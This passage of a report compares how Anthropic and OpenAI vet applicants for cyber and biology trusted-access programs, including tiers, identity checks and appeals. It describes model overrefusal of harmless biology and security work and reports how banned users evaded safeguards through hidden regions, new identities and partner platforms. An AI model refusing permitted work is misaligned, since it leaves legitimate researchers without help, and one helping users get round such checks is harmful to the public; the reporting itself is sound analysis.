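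The first condition is partly a criterion, because an organization knows whether it has permission to test a particular system. But Anthropic lists no documents to prove this permission, although it lists many for the tier below. The term "systemically important" is also open to interpretation. In December, Anthropic's examples were flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure. Reports of the October announcement, including ETV Bharat's, had also mentioned telecom networks and government administrative networks. A firm that tests telephone networks would probably still qualify, because Anthropic's list only gives examples, but the firm can't confirm this from the page.

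The boundary between Red Team Access and the higher tier can be hard to place. According to NexPanama, Red Team users may test ordinary IT systems in critical sectors but will be blocked if they try to test high-risk safety systems. A team could use Red Team Access to simulate an attack on a power company's office IT systems. But if an attacker could get from those systems to the equipment that controls the grid, the most important part of the exercise might fall in the higher tier.

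The second condition is hard to meet without having used the lower tier. Applicants can read which kinds of work Red Team Access covers, but they can't know exactly where the safeguards will stop the model until they try it. Anthropic gives applicants the lower tier during the review if they qualify for it, but they can't edit their application after submitting it. The safest approach is probably to join Red Team Access, record what the safeguards block, and then apply for more access.

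The page also gives no standard for what would satisfy Anthropic or the US government in their joint review. For these reasons, a Specialized application depends mostly on a set of factors, although the applicant can check the security controls as easily as in the other tiers.

| Tier | What an applicant can check before applying | What Anthropic judges |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Paid plan, identity documents or business registration, login and API key controls | Whether the description of the security work is good enough |
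| Red Team Access | Organization status, plan, most security controls, and most documents in the matching row | How recent a CVE credit must be, how good the reports and references are, and whether to approve an applicant that matches a row |
| Specialized Access | Organization status, plan, most security controls, and whether it has permission to test a given system | Whether the system is important enough and the need is real, decided jointly with the US government |

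### Conditions after approval

Approved organizations must stay within user limits. In Claude Console, every administrator counts toward the limit of 75 or 25, even those who never do security work. An organization that exceeds its limit loses CVP access in all its workspaces until its user count is back within the limit. In the two higher tiers, an organization can add only members of the team named in its application.

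Anthropic also keeps records of what members do. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for the Claude Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work under the CVP. Anthropic doesn't explain on the page how to qualify for an exemption, and it refers customers of Amazon's Bedrock platform to their account team. A security team that handles confidential data can therefore meet every condition for its tier without knowing whether it can accept the terms. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the records in cloud storage they control, but this option wasn't generally available by 2 December.

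### Refusal and removal

Anthropic emails each applicant a decision or a request for more information. It doesn't promise to explain refusals, and the page describes no appeal. A refused applicant keeps any lower tier that Anthropic approved and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence.

The whole process can take much longer than the seven-day wait to reapply. The invented testing firm, for example, might attach an out-of-date client reference and be unable to correct it after submitting. If Anthropic refuses the application instead of asking for a better document, the firm waits two weeks for the refusal, one week before it can reapply and two more weeks for the second answer. That five-week total assumes Anthropic meets its target speed, and in December Red Team reviews were running slower than that. The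 firm would probably have Defense Access in the meantime, but the test results suggest that it would work poorly for simulating full attacks.

Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion", but only if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving customers without the separate approval, for example, clearly breaks the program's terms and is grounds for removal. In less obvious cases, Anthropic decides for itself whether a violation occurred, and the page doesn't mention advance notice or a chance for the member to respond.

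## What must cyber defenders show to get access from OpenAI?

Individuals who want to join Daybreak, OpenAI's current name for Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), must prove who they are and secure their accounts. OpenAI describes those steps in detail, down to the type of security key. Organizations go through a business check and an internal review, but OpenAI publishes much less about how it decides.

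### From three levels to two tiers

In June 2026, TAC had three levels, according to OpenAI's help article *Trusted Access for Cyber*. The default was GPT‑5.5 with ordinary safeguards. At the second level, verified defenders used the same model with safeguards that blocked less of their work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking that fixes worked. OpenAI considered this level enough for most defenders. The third level was GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a separate model for simulated attacks and penetration testing. OpenAI described it as the most permissive of the three and paired it with stronger verification and account controls.

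In the June article, OpenAI also said that a purchase alone wouldn't guarantee access to GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, and by November it said the same of Daybreak as a whole. OpenAI could still favor a large customer over a small one when both are acceptable. Only customers who were already approved can now use GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, and OpenAI plans to remove it from its API on 1 February 2027.

In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with Daybreak Blue, for general models, and Daybreak Red, which adds the specialized ones. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who called the tiers "a good first step". He said Blue closed a gap that had left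 staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unable to use frontier models while responding to a break-in.

OpenAI has since released several newer models, and Blue doesn't give access to all of them. "Reduced refusals" is OpenAI's term for safeguards that block less security work. As of 30 November, the rules were as follows.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
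|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
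| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

### Who can use Astra and GPT‑6 Cyber for restricted work

Only organizations with Red approval can use GPT‑6 Astra with reduced refusals. Their staff who are enabled only for Blue can do so too. A freelancer with Blue on a personal account gets Astra with the same safeguards as the public, and has to switch to GPT‑6 Sol or GPT‑6 Luna to benefit from the approval.

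The difference can be large. On RemoteExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI reported in November, GPT‑6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra with Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI may have intended the refusals, since the tasks involved developing remote exploits, which isn't among the uses it recommends for Blue. But some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the guardrails from freely downloadable models, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). In late November, OpenAI said it was working to make Astra refuse less often with Blue.

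Any Red organization can use GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, but GPT‑6 Cyber is harder to get. OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are under its Preparedness Framework, and it classed GPT‑6 Cyber as "Critical", one level above GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. At launch on 5 November, OpenAI offered GPT‑6 Cyber to "select Daybreak Red customers" and promised to expand access over time. Its help pages don't explain what a Red organization must show to get it.

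According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organization that uses GPT‑6 Cyber through the API must by default list the network addresses from which it will send requests. If it has zero data retention, it generally also needs an arrangement called Private Safety Processing. These are setup requirements, and a company could prepare for all of them without knowing whether OpenAI will select it.

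### An individual's application

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says that some individuals have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for one. In November, OpenAI asked individual applicants to do the following:

1. Be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. The applicant registers at least two secure ways to sign in.
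3. Include at least one physical security key that meets FIDO2, a standard for signing in without a password. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.
4. Pass an identity check, which only becomes available once the plan and account security are in order.
5. Choose the hardware key to use for Daybreak, then check the result.

Most of these are criteria in the strict sense, because applicants can check whether they meet them. They can look up the exact model of their security key in a public directory of certified products, and OpenAI names two models it doesn't accept. The requirements also create a risk, because someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

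None of the listed steps tests the applicant's knowledge of security. OpenAI says it may ask about defensive work and capabilities during the review, but it doesn't require a certificate or a record of reported flaws. A student with no track record can therefore complete every step, but there is also no qualification that guarantees access for an experienced researcher.

OpenAI says applicants can complete every step and still be ineligible, and users have described this happening. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher reported passing the identity check run by Persona, an outside company, and then seeing a message that their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". The same message covers a blurred ID photo, which an applicant could replace, and an ineligible account, which they wouldn't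 know how to fix.

Work accounts create another problem because Advanced Account Security isn't available for accounts that an employer manages. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* reports having had access since April through an account with a work email address. Support suggested a personal account, but that account failed verification with the same message. Nobody has independently checked these users' reports, but they are consistent with OpenAI's published rules, which require a new account to qualify afresh.

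Applicants must also be in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak, but its troubleshooting page doesn't list those regions. An applicant may therefore buy a hardware key before finding out that Daybreak isn't available in their region.

### An organization's application

Businesses apply through OpenAI's products, and governments have a separate application. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both the API and ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

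After the organization submits the form, Persona emails its contact to verify the business. OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks" and tells the organization whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. During the review, OpenAI may ask about the organization's security capabilities, the work it wants to do, and the workspace it expects to use. OpenAI doesn't explain what would make an organization suitable.

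OpenAI decides eligibility for Red separately, and having Blue doesn't guarantee it. An organization with Red must require its staff to use single sign-on, logging in through a system the organization controls. In an earlier notice about account security, OpenAI let organizations attest that this system resists phishing instead of adopting the protections it required of individuals.

Daybreak is still off by default after approval, and an owner must enable it for named users or a particular API project. OpenAI's onboarding guide suggests testing access by asking the model to write a working exploit for CVE‑2025‑55182, a known flaw in the web software React, and to run it only on a local machine. OpenAI warns that a refusal doesn't prove that access is missing. The cause could be a wrong setting, an old API key or a safeguard that also applies to approved customers.

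### The requirements on the form

In late November, OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, began with two "requirements to join". Applicants had to complete the form accurately and in full, and be willing to answer further questions from OpenAI before and after getting access. The form then asked whether the applicant was a government body or was working on behalf of one.

Both requirements are technically criteria, but they do little to distinguish one honest applicant from another. A bank's security team, a two-person testing company and a student club could all meet them, and someone planning an attack could claim to. They set out how an applicant must behave during the process without describing who will get in.

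The second requirement is still useful to OpenAI because, if a member's activity later looks odd, the company can ask for an explanation and treat a failure to answer as a breach of its conditions. The form doesn't limit what OpenAI may ask for, so a security team that handles confidential material can't know in advance whether it will be able to answer.

### The factors behind the decision

OpenAI weighs identity and trust verification, the intended use, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and "risk considerations". It introduces these factors with "such as", so the list is incomplete.

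Applicants can act on two of these by gathering their identity or business documents and comparing their planned work with the published uses. Blue's uses are sorting reported flaws by urgency, reviewing code, analyzing malware, building ways to detect attacks, responding to incidents and checking fixes. Red's are advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. A team that wants to develop exploits can at least tell that Blue is the wrong tier.

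"Risk considerations" could cover many things, including an applicant's country, clients, past use of ChatGPT or weak internal controls. OpenAI doesn't say which of these it considers, or whether one concern is enough for it to refuse access.

An earlier post makes the ecosystem factor a little clearer. In it, OpenAI said it wanted participants to push defensive research forward, share their discoveries and turn them into "stronger protection for everyone". This favors people whose work reaches beyond their own employer. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used by thousands of companies would seem to fit the factor better than a regional hospital's security team that protects half a million patients but never publishes its findings. The hospital could argue that keeping its systems running also strengthens security for everyone who depends on it, but it's unclear from OpenAI's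 text whether that argument counts.

The factor could matter a lot for Red or GPT‑6 Cyber, where OpenAI has to choose among organizations that have all passed the business check. It may matter less for Blue, because OpenAI wants most defenders to start there. This is only an inference, because OpenAI doesn't give the factors different weights for different tiers.

| Access | What an applicant can check before applying | What it can't predict |
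|---|---|---|
| Blue, individual | Age, paid plan, account security, hardware key | Whether the region qualifies, and what else the eligibility check looks for |
| Blue, organization | Business documents, and whether the work fits the permitted uses | How OpenAI judges suitability and weighs the factors |
| Red | The same, plus single sign-on | What "separate eligibility" requires |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | Red approval and the technical setup | Which Red organizations OpenAI will select |

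### Permitted use and the members' data

Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They must also accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which prohibits dual-use work done with malicious intent or beyond the permission given. For example, a penetration tester with permission to test only a company's website would break the policy by also testing its payroll system.

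It is less clear whether firms that sell security testing qualify. The help page allows work on other people's systems with permission, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. A testing firm with a client's written permission therefore seems to qualify under the help page but not under the onboarding guide. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner program.

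In late October, OpenAI emailed members that from 29 November it would train its models on Blue sessions from personal accounts, even when the user had turned training off. Business customers were exempt. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, members felt misled because the account security that Daybreak requires turns training off automatically, and OpenAI planned to override that setting.

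OpenAI said it would train its models on cybersecurity experts' chats to improve its safeguards against misuse. But these chats may contain unpatched flaws or a client's private code. After complaints, OpenAI promised a way to opt out, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI didn't explain whether it would filter out unpatched flaws or have people read the chats. On 5 November it told customers they could keep opting out of training, The Vanguard USA reported, citing CyberScoop.

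The same email ended individuals' API access to Blue from 20 November. Their API keys still work, but the usual refusals apply again. Individuals can keep using Blue in Codex or move to a business account. A freelancer who had built an automatic scanner on the API would have to restructure their work or apply again as a business.

### Refusal, removal and waiting

OpenAI says the identity check may be quick, but the final timing depends on the wider review and account setup. It publishes no target for how long a review takes, so an organization that needs help during an attack can't count on getting access before the attack is over.

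Refused applicants have little recourse. They can try again if the verification system offers another attempt, but if the account remains ineligible, Support can't override the decision, grant access or give details about the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it leaves an honest applicant no way to spot a mistake, such as a misread birth date. OpenAI's help pages don't mention an appeal to anyone outside Support.

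OpenAI's rules on removal are clearest for account security. A member can lose Blue by turning off Advanced Account Security, removing the only qualifying key or leaving an eligible plan. OpenAI notifies the member which requirement changed, and the member can fix it and apply again. For other eligibility or policy decisions, OpenAI tells members only to follow the instructions in their notice.

In August, OpenAI corrected a technical problem in its verification process, removed some individuals' Blue access, apologized and asked them to apply again. It warned that it would review them under its current requirements and might not restore their access. OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear whether the system had wrongly approved these people or had lost track of valid approvals. If it had lost track of valid approvals, a new review without an appeal would be a poor remedy for the people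 affected.

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum user reports losing access to Blue through a technical error after using it for more than a month. They then received what Support called a "definitive eligibility result" against them, and Support said it couldn't restore the earlier result. This is one person's account and may leave out a good reason for the refusal, but the user had no way to learn of any such reason.

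### Why OpenAI uses automated checks

OpenAI wants to admit many defenders quickly. In August, it argued that attackers will use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, which leaves defenders little time to prepare. It considers wide access crucial despite the risks of misuse. In April, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Staff couldn't easily interview that many people, but an automated identity check can handle them, and it requires the same proof from unknown and famous researchers.

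This is a good reason to automate the identity check but a weaker one to withhold explanations, since an automated system could at least show applicants whether the problem was their document, region or account.

A criminal with a genuine passport can still pass an identity check. OpenAI acknowledges on its form that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it combines them with monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations.

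Some mistakes in granting access to Blue are tolerable because its power is limited. In the August test of advanced requests, Blue raised GPT‑5.6 Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so an attacker who got access would have gained little help with that kind of work. An attacker could do much more harm with Red, which justifies a closer look at each applicant. But Red applicants also have the least information about what they must show, because OpenAI replaced the automated steps with a review whose standard it hasn't published.

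### OpenAI and Anthropic on the four tests

Applicants can read both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules before applying. Anthropic's are more useful to a team that does offensive work, because they list the documents that count toward Red Team Access, while OpenAI lists nothing comparable for Red. OpenAI is at least as exact about how individuals must secure their accounts. Both companies changed their rules during the autumn. It is hard to judge how consistently either company applies its rules, because their help pages don't report how many applicants they refuse or why. Neither describes an appeal process, but Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and sets target times for two of its three tiers. OpenAI sets no target times and lets applicants try again only in some cases.

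## What must biology and biosecurity researchers show?

OpenAI's biology programs are for organizations and research teams, and applicants mostly have to show that an institution supervises them. OpenAI has no program for biologists working alone, although a freelance security tester can get reduced safeguards from OpenAI or Anthropic with identity documents and a well-protected account. Anthropic's biology program is newer, and the company has been setting it up with the US government.

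### Why biology vetting differs from cyber vetting

An AI developer has a reason to tolerate more wrongful refusals in biology than in cybersecurity, because a mistaken approval in biology can do damage that nobody can undo. A software maker can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user, sometimes within days, but nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to develop vaccines against new epidemic threats in 100 days. Even if it succeeds, an outbreak could spread for more than three months before a vaccine is ready.

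Biology requests are also at least as ambiguous as security requests. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing, as OpenAI noted in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), so most serious biologists work at an institution. This makes vetting easier, because many institutions have a biosafety committee that reviews risky experiments before they begin. The committee's approval would be useful evidence because it would show that somebody other than the applicant and the AI developer had examined the project. But these committees mainly review laboratory work, so a group that only designs molecules on a computer may have no approval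 to show.

### OpenAI's routes

OpenAI offers biologists two access programs for its ordinary models. It offers other ways to access GPT‑Rosalind, a separate model for life-science research that it introduced in April 2026.

| Route | Who may apply | What OpenAI weighs | What it grants | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | "Select institutions" with a service agreement | Governance, biosafety and security controls, intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Which institutions it selects, and what level of control is enough |
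| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations, including new customers | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, internal controls | Use of ordinary models for approved biology work | Which safeguards change after approval |
| GPT‑Rosalind research preview | "Eligible institutions" | Public benefit, governance, security | GPT‑Rosalind | What makes an institution eligible, and how many places there are |
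| Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams, mission-driven companies and other qualified teams, worldwide | Public benefit and value for defense against biological threats | GPT‑Rosalind at OpenAI's expense, with launch support | How OpenAI chooses among good projects |
| GPT‑Rosalind for governments | Selected US government and allied partners | An "approved" public health or biodefense mission | GPT‑Rosalind | Who approves the mission, and which allies count |

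OpenAI's pages for these routes don't give a target time for a decision, a renewal period or a way to appeal.

The Special Access Program appears to be the oldest route. OpenAI links it to the safety documentation for ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 model and the first the company treated as highly capable in biology. Members get fuller answers in dual-use areas, but the models still refuse weapons-related requests. It is also the only route for which OpenAI says it considers the applicant's biosafety controls, which is surprising because a biosafety record is probably the most relevant evidence a laboratory has.

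Trusted Access for Biology Research is easier to apply for because an organization doesn't need an existing contract. The September version of OpenAI's application page, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, listed four requirements. Two are similar to those on the Daybreak form: applicants must complete the application accurately and be willing to answer further questions. The third is that applicants have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply for their organization. The fourth is that their research purpose is consistent with the institution's mission.

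The mission requirement could screen out an advertising agency that suddenly wants help with bacterial genetics. It's much weaker against a company founded to gain access, because the founders choose its mission.

The contract attached to the form contains more demanding conditions. The customer must declare that it has:

- misconduct policies and channels for reporting misconduct, such as anonymous reporting;
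- basic controls on insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it), such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate;
- a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the program.

These are close to criteria, although the examples don't make it entirely clear how elaborate the controls must be. OpenAI also asks applicants to tick whichever statements "apply", so it's unclear whether leaving one unticked would disqualify them.

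Once admitted, the customer must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover certain costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund.

The July version of OpenAI's *Request access* set out three principles for access to GPT‑Rosalind. The organization should do legitimate research with clear public benefit. It should have strong governance, which again means misconduct reporting, insider-risk controls and a designated person responsible for safety. It should restrict access to people with an approved need and remove them promptly when that need ends. The person who submits the form then goes through a government ID check and provides basic business information.

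A laboratory can check its own access controls, but whether its work has a "clear public benefit" is a matter of judgment. A company developing an expensive drug for a rare disease might think the benefit is obvious, while a reviewer might see an ordinary commercial project. The preview is also a limited release, so OpenAI can turn away an applicant that satisfies all three principles. OpenAI tells unsuccessful applicants only that they may be eligible later.

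OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 for teams building defenses against outbreaks and biological attacks. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* gives early warning, epidemic modeling and screening as examples of suitable work. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that check orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. In the same announcement, OpenAI described work with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and extended access to CEPI. An applicant can learn more about OpenAI's preferences from these examples than from the phrase "trusted developers", though all four organizations are specialists and three are large, established institutions.

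In June, OpenAI named the government route Government Trusted Access and added conditions of use. Agencies would do work within set limits through authorized users, protect their data and have experts review the scientific results. The plan also contains the clearest exclusion in any of OpenAI's biology documents. Approved uses don't include planning or carrying out dangerous gain-of-function research, as a US executive order defines it. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, such as spreading more easily. Because OpenAI didn't write the definition, applicants can check their project against a text the company can't change.

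### Anthropic's program

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. When its safeguards flag a question, an older, less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In early August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its classifiers, the small AI systems that flag risky requests, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Most of the improvement was for everyday uses, such as understanding symptoms or lab results. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5. Professional virologists depend on admission to a trusted access program more than most cyber defenders do, because the safeguards block their central work.

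On 27 August, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our support for scientists* that it was working "in partnership with the US government" on a program that would let life-science professionals use Mythos-class models, its most capable, for research and development. It had already enrolled the first participants but didn't name them or explain how it had chosen them, so this program, like Project Glasswing, had members before any rules for joining were public.

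The announcement doesn't specify what the partnership involves. The government could be advising on which research is dangerous, checking applicants against its own records, or approving each one, as it does for the highest cyber tier. Applicants would want to know which, since a foreign university, for example, might accept that Anthropic will judge its science but hesitate to send unpublished work to a US agency.

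Anthropic opened the program in beta in September as the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP). It reportedly has two kinds of approval. Approval for standard use covers a team and needs renewal every year, while approval for high-risk use covers a single project and needs renewal every six months. These terms come from secondhand sources and should be treated as provisional. Anthropic's August announcement mentions neither the two kinds of approval nor a renewal period.

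If the reports are right, a three-year project would need two renewals under standard use and five under high-risk use. Shorter approvals let Anthropic react when a project changes direction or a newer model makes the same work more dangerous. But a laboratory that has hired staff and ordered materials for three years would be relying on six-month approvals. It would need to know what Anthropic checks at renewal and whether access continues during the review.

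When approval is by team, researchers judged trustworthy can pursue many projects. When it is by project, even a famous laboratory would have to show each time that the particular work is worth the risk.

Anthropic strictly requires institutional affiliation elsewhere, to decide who gets a discount. Its team plan for scientists, which offers 10,000 free or discounted seats, requires a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a research group) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. That rule is easy to check but has little to do with safety. Biologists on the plan were still limited to the Opus models. Scientists at start-ups can't register for the plan, but any researcher can apply to Anthropic for separate credits of up to $50,000 per project.

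### The same project from a university and a start-up

Suppose a university virology group and a three-person start-up propose identical projects to predict which changes in a circulating virus would make an existing vaccine less effective, so that manufacturers can update the vaccine sooner. The same predictions could interest someone who wanted the vaccine to fail. Both teams would work only on computers, and their scientists have similar training.

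The university is more likely than the start-up to meet the first condition of OpenAI's Special Access Program. It may well have a service agreement already, or a purchasing office that can negotiate one. The start-up probably has neither an agreement nor an account representative to ask for the application. A commercial relationship may help OpenAI know whom it is dealing with, but it is not evidence that one version of the project is safer than the other.

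The university and the start-up both get further with Trusted Access for Biology Research. Both can prove who they are, and the project fits both missions, since the start-up exists to do it. They differ in their internal controls. The university has a misconduct office, staff who manage accounts, and officials outside the virology group who could oversee its access. The start-up can quickly write a misconduct policy, but with only three people it couldn't keep a complaint anonymous for long, and whoever monitored insider threats would also be one of the people being monitored.

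That condition does track risk to some extent. Almost anybody can register a company, and three founders who agreed to misuse the model could do it without anyone else noticing, whereas a university researcher has colleagues and administrators who might ask questions.

Still, a misconduct office rarely sees what a small research group types into a model. The two teams might have about the same day-to-day supervision, yet the university would get credit for offices that never look at the project. A large university also has far more people who could misuse an account. The condition seems to measure whether an organization has the means to supervise its researchers. Institutional standing makes that much easier to show, but it doesn't show that anyone supervises this particular project.

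The start-up could pay an outside firm to take anonymous reports and ask a scientific adviser with no stake in the company to oversee access. OpenAI lists its controls as examples, so these substitutes might be enough, but the start-up can't tell before it applies.

Rosalind Biodefense is probably the start-up's best route to an OpenAI model. The project is about preparedness, OpenAI invites mission-driven companies, and the start-up would pay for access. It would still need a "clear public benefit", and the announcement doesn't explain whether the governance principles for ordinary GPT‑Rosalind applicants also apply.

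Anthropic reportedly approves access by project, which could treat start-ups and universities more equally because the reviewer would start with the same piece of work. That advantage would disappear if Anthropic also required a university-style compliance office. It might be fairer to both to require an independent biosafety expert to review the specific project, which a start-up could pay for and a university could arrange internally.

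### Whether affiliation is good evidence

Anthropic's investigations give a reason not to rely on affiliation alone. In September it published a report on misuse of Claude that included five biology cases. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* quotes the report's account of a researcher outside the US who was planning work on bird flu involving mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. Anthropic described the setting as a "credible institutional context" and thought the researcher's group probably had physical access to virus samples. It estimated that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

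In another case, affiliation made Anthropic more suspicious. A grant application proposed gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. It suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. So an institution's name can count for or against an applicant. Neither developer explains on its biology pages how it treats military links.

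Five cases can't establish how well affiliation predicts safe use. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and its account doesn't compare these researchers with those who had no institution. These people also hadn't passed through a vetting program. They had evaded Anthropic's controls, for instance by hiding that they were in a region where it doesn't offer Claude. The cases do show that researchers at a credible institution can be doing work that Anthropic considers too dangerous to assist.

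They also show why the developer has to know who is using an approved account. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator returned within days and later used subscriptions under new identities. People using the operator's platform kept reaching Claude through partner companies with zero data retention. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring GPT‑Rosalind customers to restrict access to approved individuals, but a vetted university may still not notice that a former student's login remains active.

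### Researchers' complaints and the developers' replies

Users complained that Fable 5 refused harmless biology questions and sometimes stopped mid-task. Anthropic replied that it had accepted these errors because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It had found in testing that the model could give a malicious actor significant help that was hard to find elsewhere. It conceded that some false alarms would remain after the August update and promised to build "trusted access pathways" for researchers.

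That reply works better for the student with a homework question than for the virologist, who gained little from the update and had to wait for the access program. The wait may also have become a bigger problem. In September, Anthropic announced stronger safeguards in its latest models against biological research that could help make weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026).

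OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and it offers special access as the remedy. But a researcher at a small institute without a service agreement can face this friction and have no way to request the application.

Some scientists dispute the developers' idea of what is dangerous. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, argued in *Science* that many, and perhaps all, of the experiments in Anthropic's September report were basic biology. He said researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature and can test them in a pseudovirus, a modified virus that stands in for the real one. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek article on the dispute, supports his argument by reporting that one of the three virus projects was looking for mutations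 that would make a poxvirus less harmful to mice.

According to Dnews, Anthropic accused these scientists of all trying to get around its restrictions. It hadn't accused them of trying to build weapons. Evading restrictions is a fair reason to ban an account, but it doesn't address Andersen's point about the research, because an honest virologist might propose the same experiment through the proper program.

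Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology research, takes nearly the opposite view from Andersen. He sees no reason to do the chikungunya work today except to threaten or cause harm. If specialists disagree this sharply about one experiment, a requirement that research be "legitimate" can't settle who gets access, and the result will depend on who reads the application. OpenAI tells GPT‑Rosalind applicants only that "a member of our team" will review their submission, and doesn't say whether that person is a biologist.

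Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the field whose researchers it vets. It has built its own biology laboratory and plans early-stage drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. It also bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery, and Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said the company always balances faster medical progress against the risks of deployment.

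His answer covers safety but not competition. A small company working on a rare disease might have to describe unpublished research to a firm that wants to treat the same disease. There is no public sign that Anthropic has refused a rival, and its staff know more about its models' risks than most outside reviewers would. But its August announcement doesn't explain who reads the applications, or whether people working on its own drug programs can see them.

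## Which rules apply to enterprise partners and early customers?

Some companies get AI models early, or on better terms, because of their business relationship with the developer. The vetting rules described so far don't cover all of these arrangements. OpenAI and Google chose the first users of new models without publishing their criteria, and Anthropic gives some benefits only to customers on particular plans or contracts. Still, there is no public sign that any of the three sells direct access to a restricted model to a customer that has failed vetting.

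### Early access to new models

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra to "a limited set of organizations" and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). The first organizations were in Daybreak, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rule for choosing among Daybreak's members.

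Daybreak may not have been the only way to get Astra early. Microsoft began offering Astra through its own Foundry Limited Access Program. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said in a quotation published by OpenAI that it was adding Astra to Devin on launch day. It already had results from its own tests, so it probably had the model before launch, although it could have run the tests that day.

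A few days' head start on the ordinary model does little harm to those who wait. Access to Astra's advanced security abilities matters more, and OpenAI handled it separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) promised these abilities first to a small group of "alpha testers" and then to Daybreak Blue, the lower Daybreak tier. Other Daybreak customers could use Astra for common defensive tasks at launch, according to Fortune (2026). But in late November, Blue members still had the same safeguards on Astra as the public, so those outside the first group had waited more than eleven weeks.

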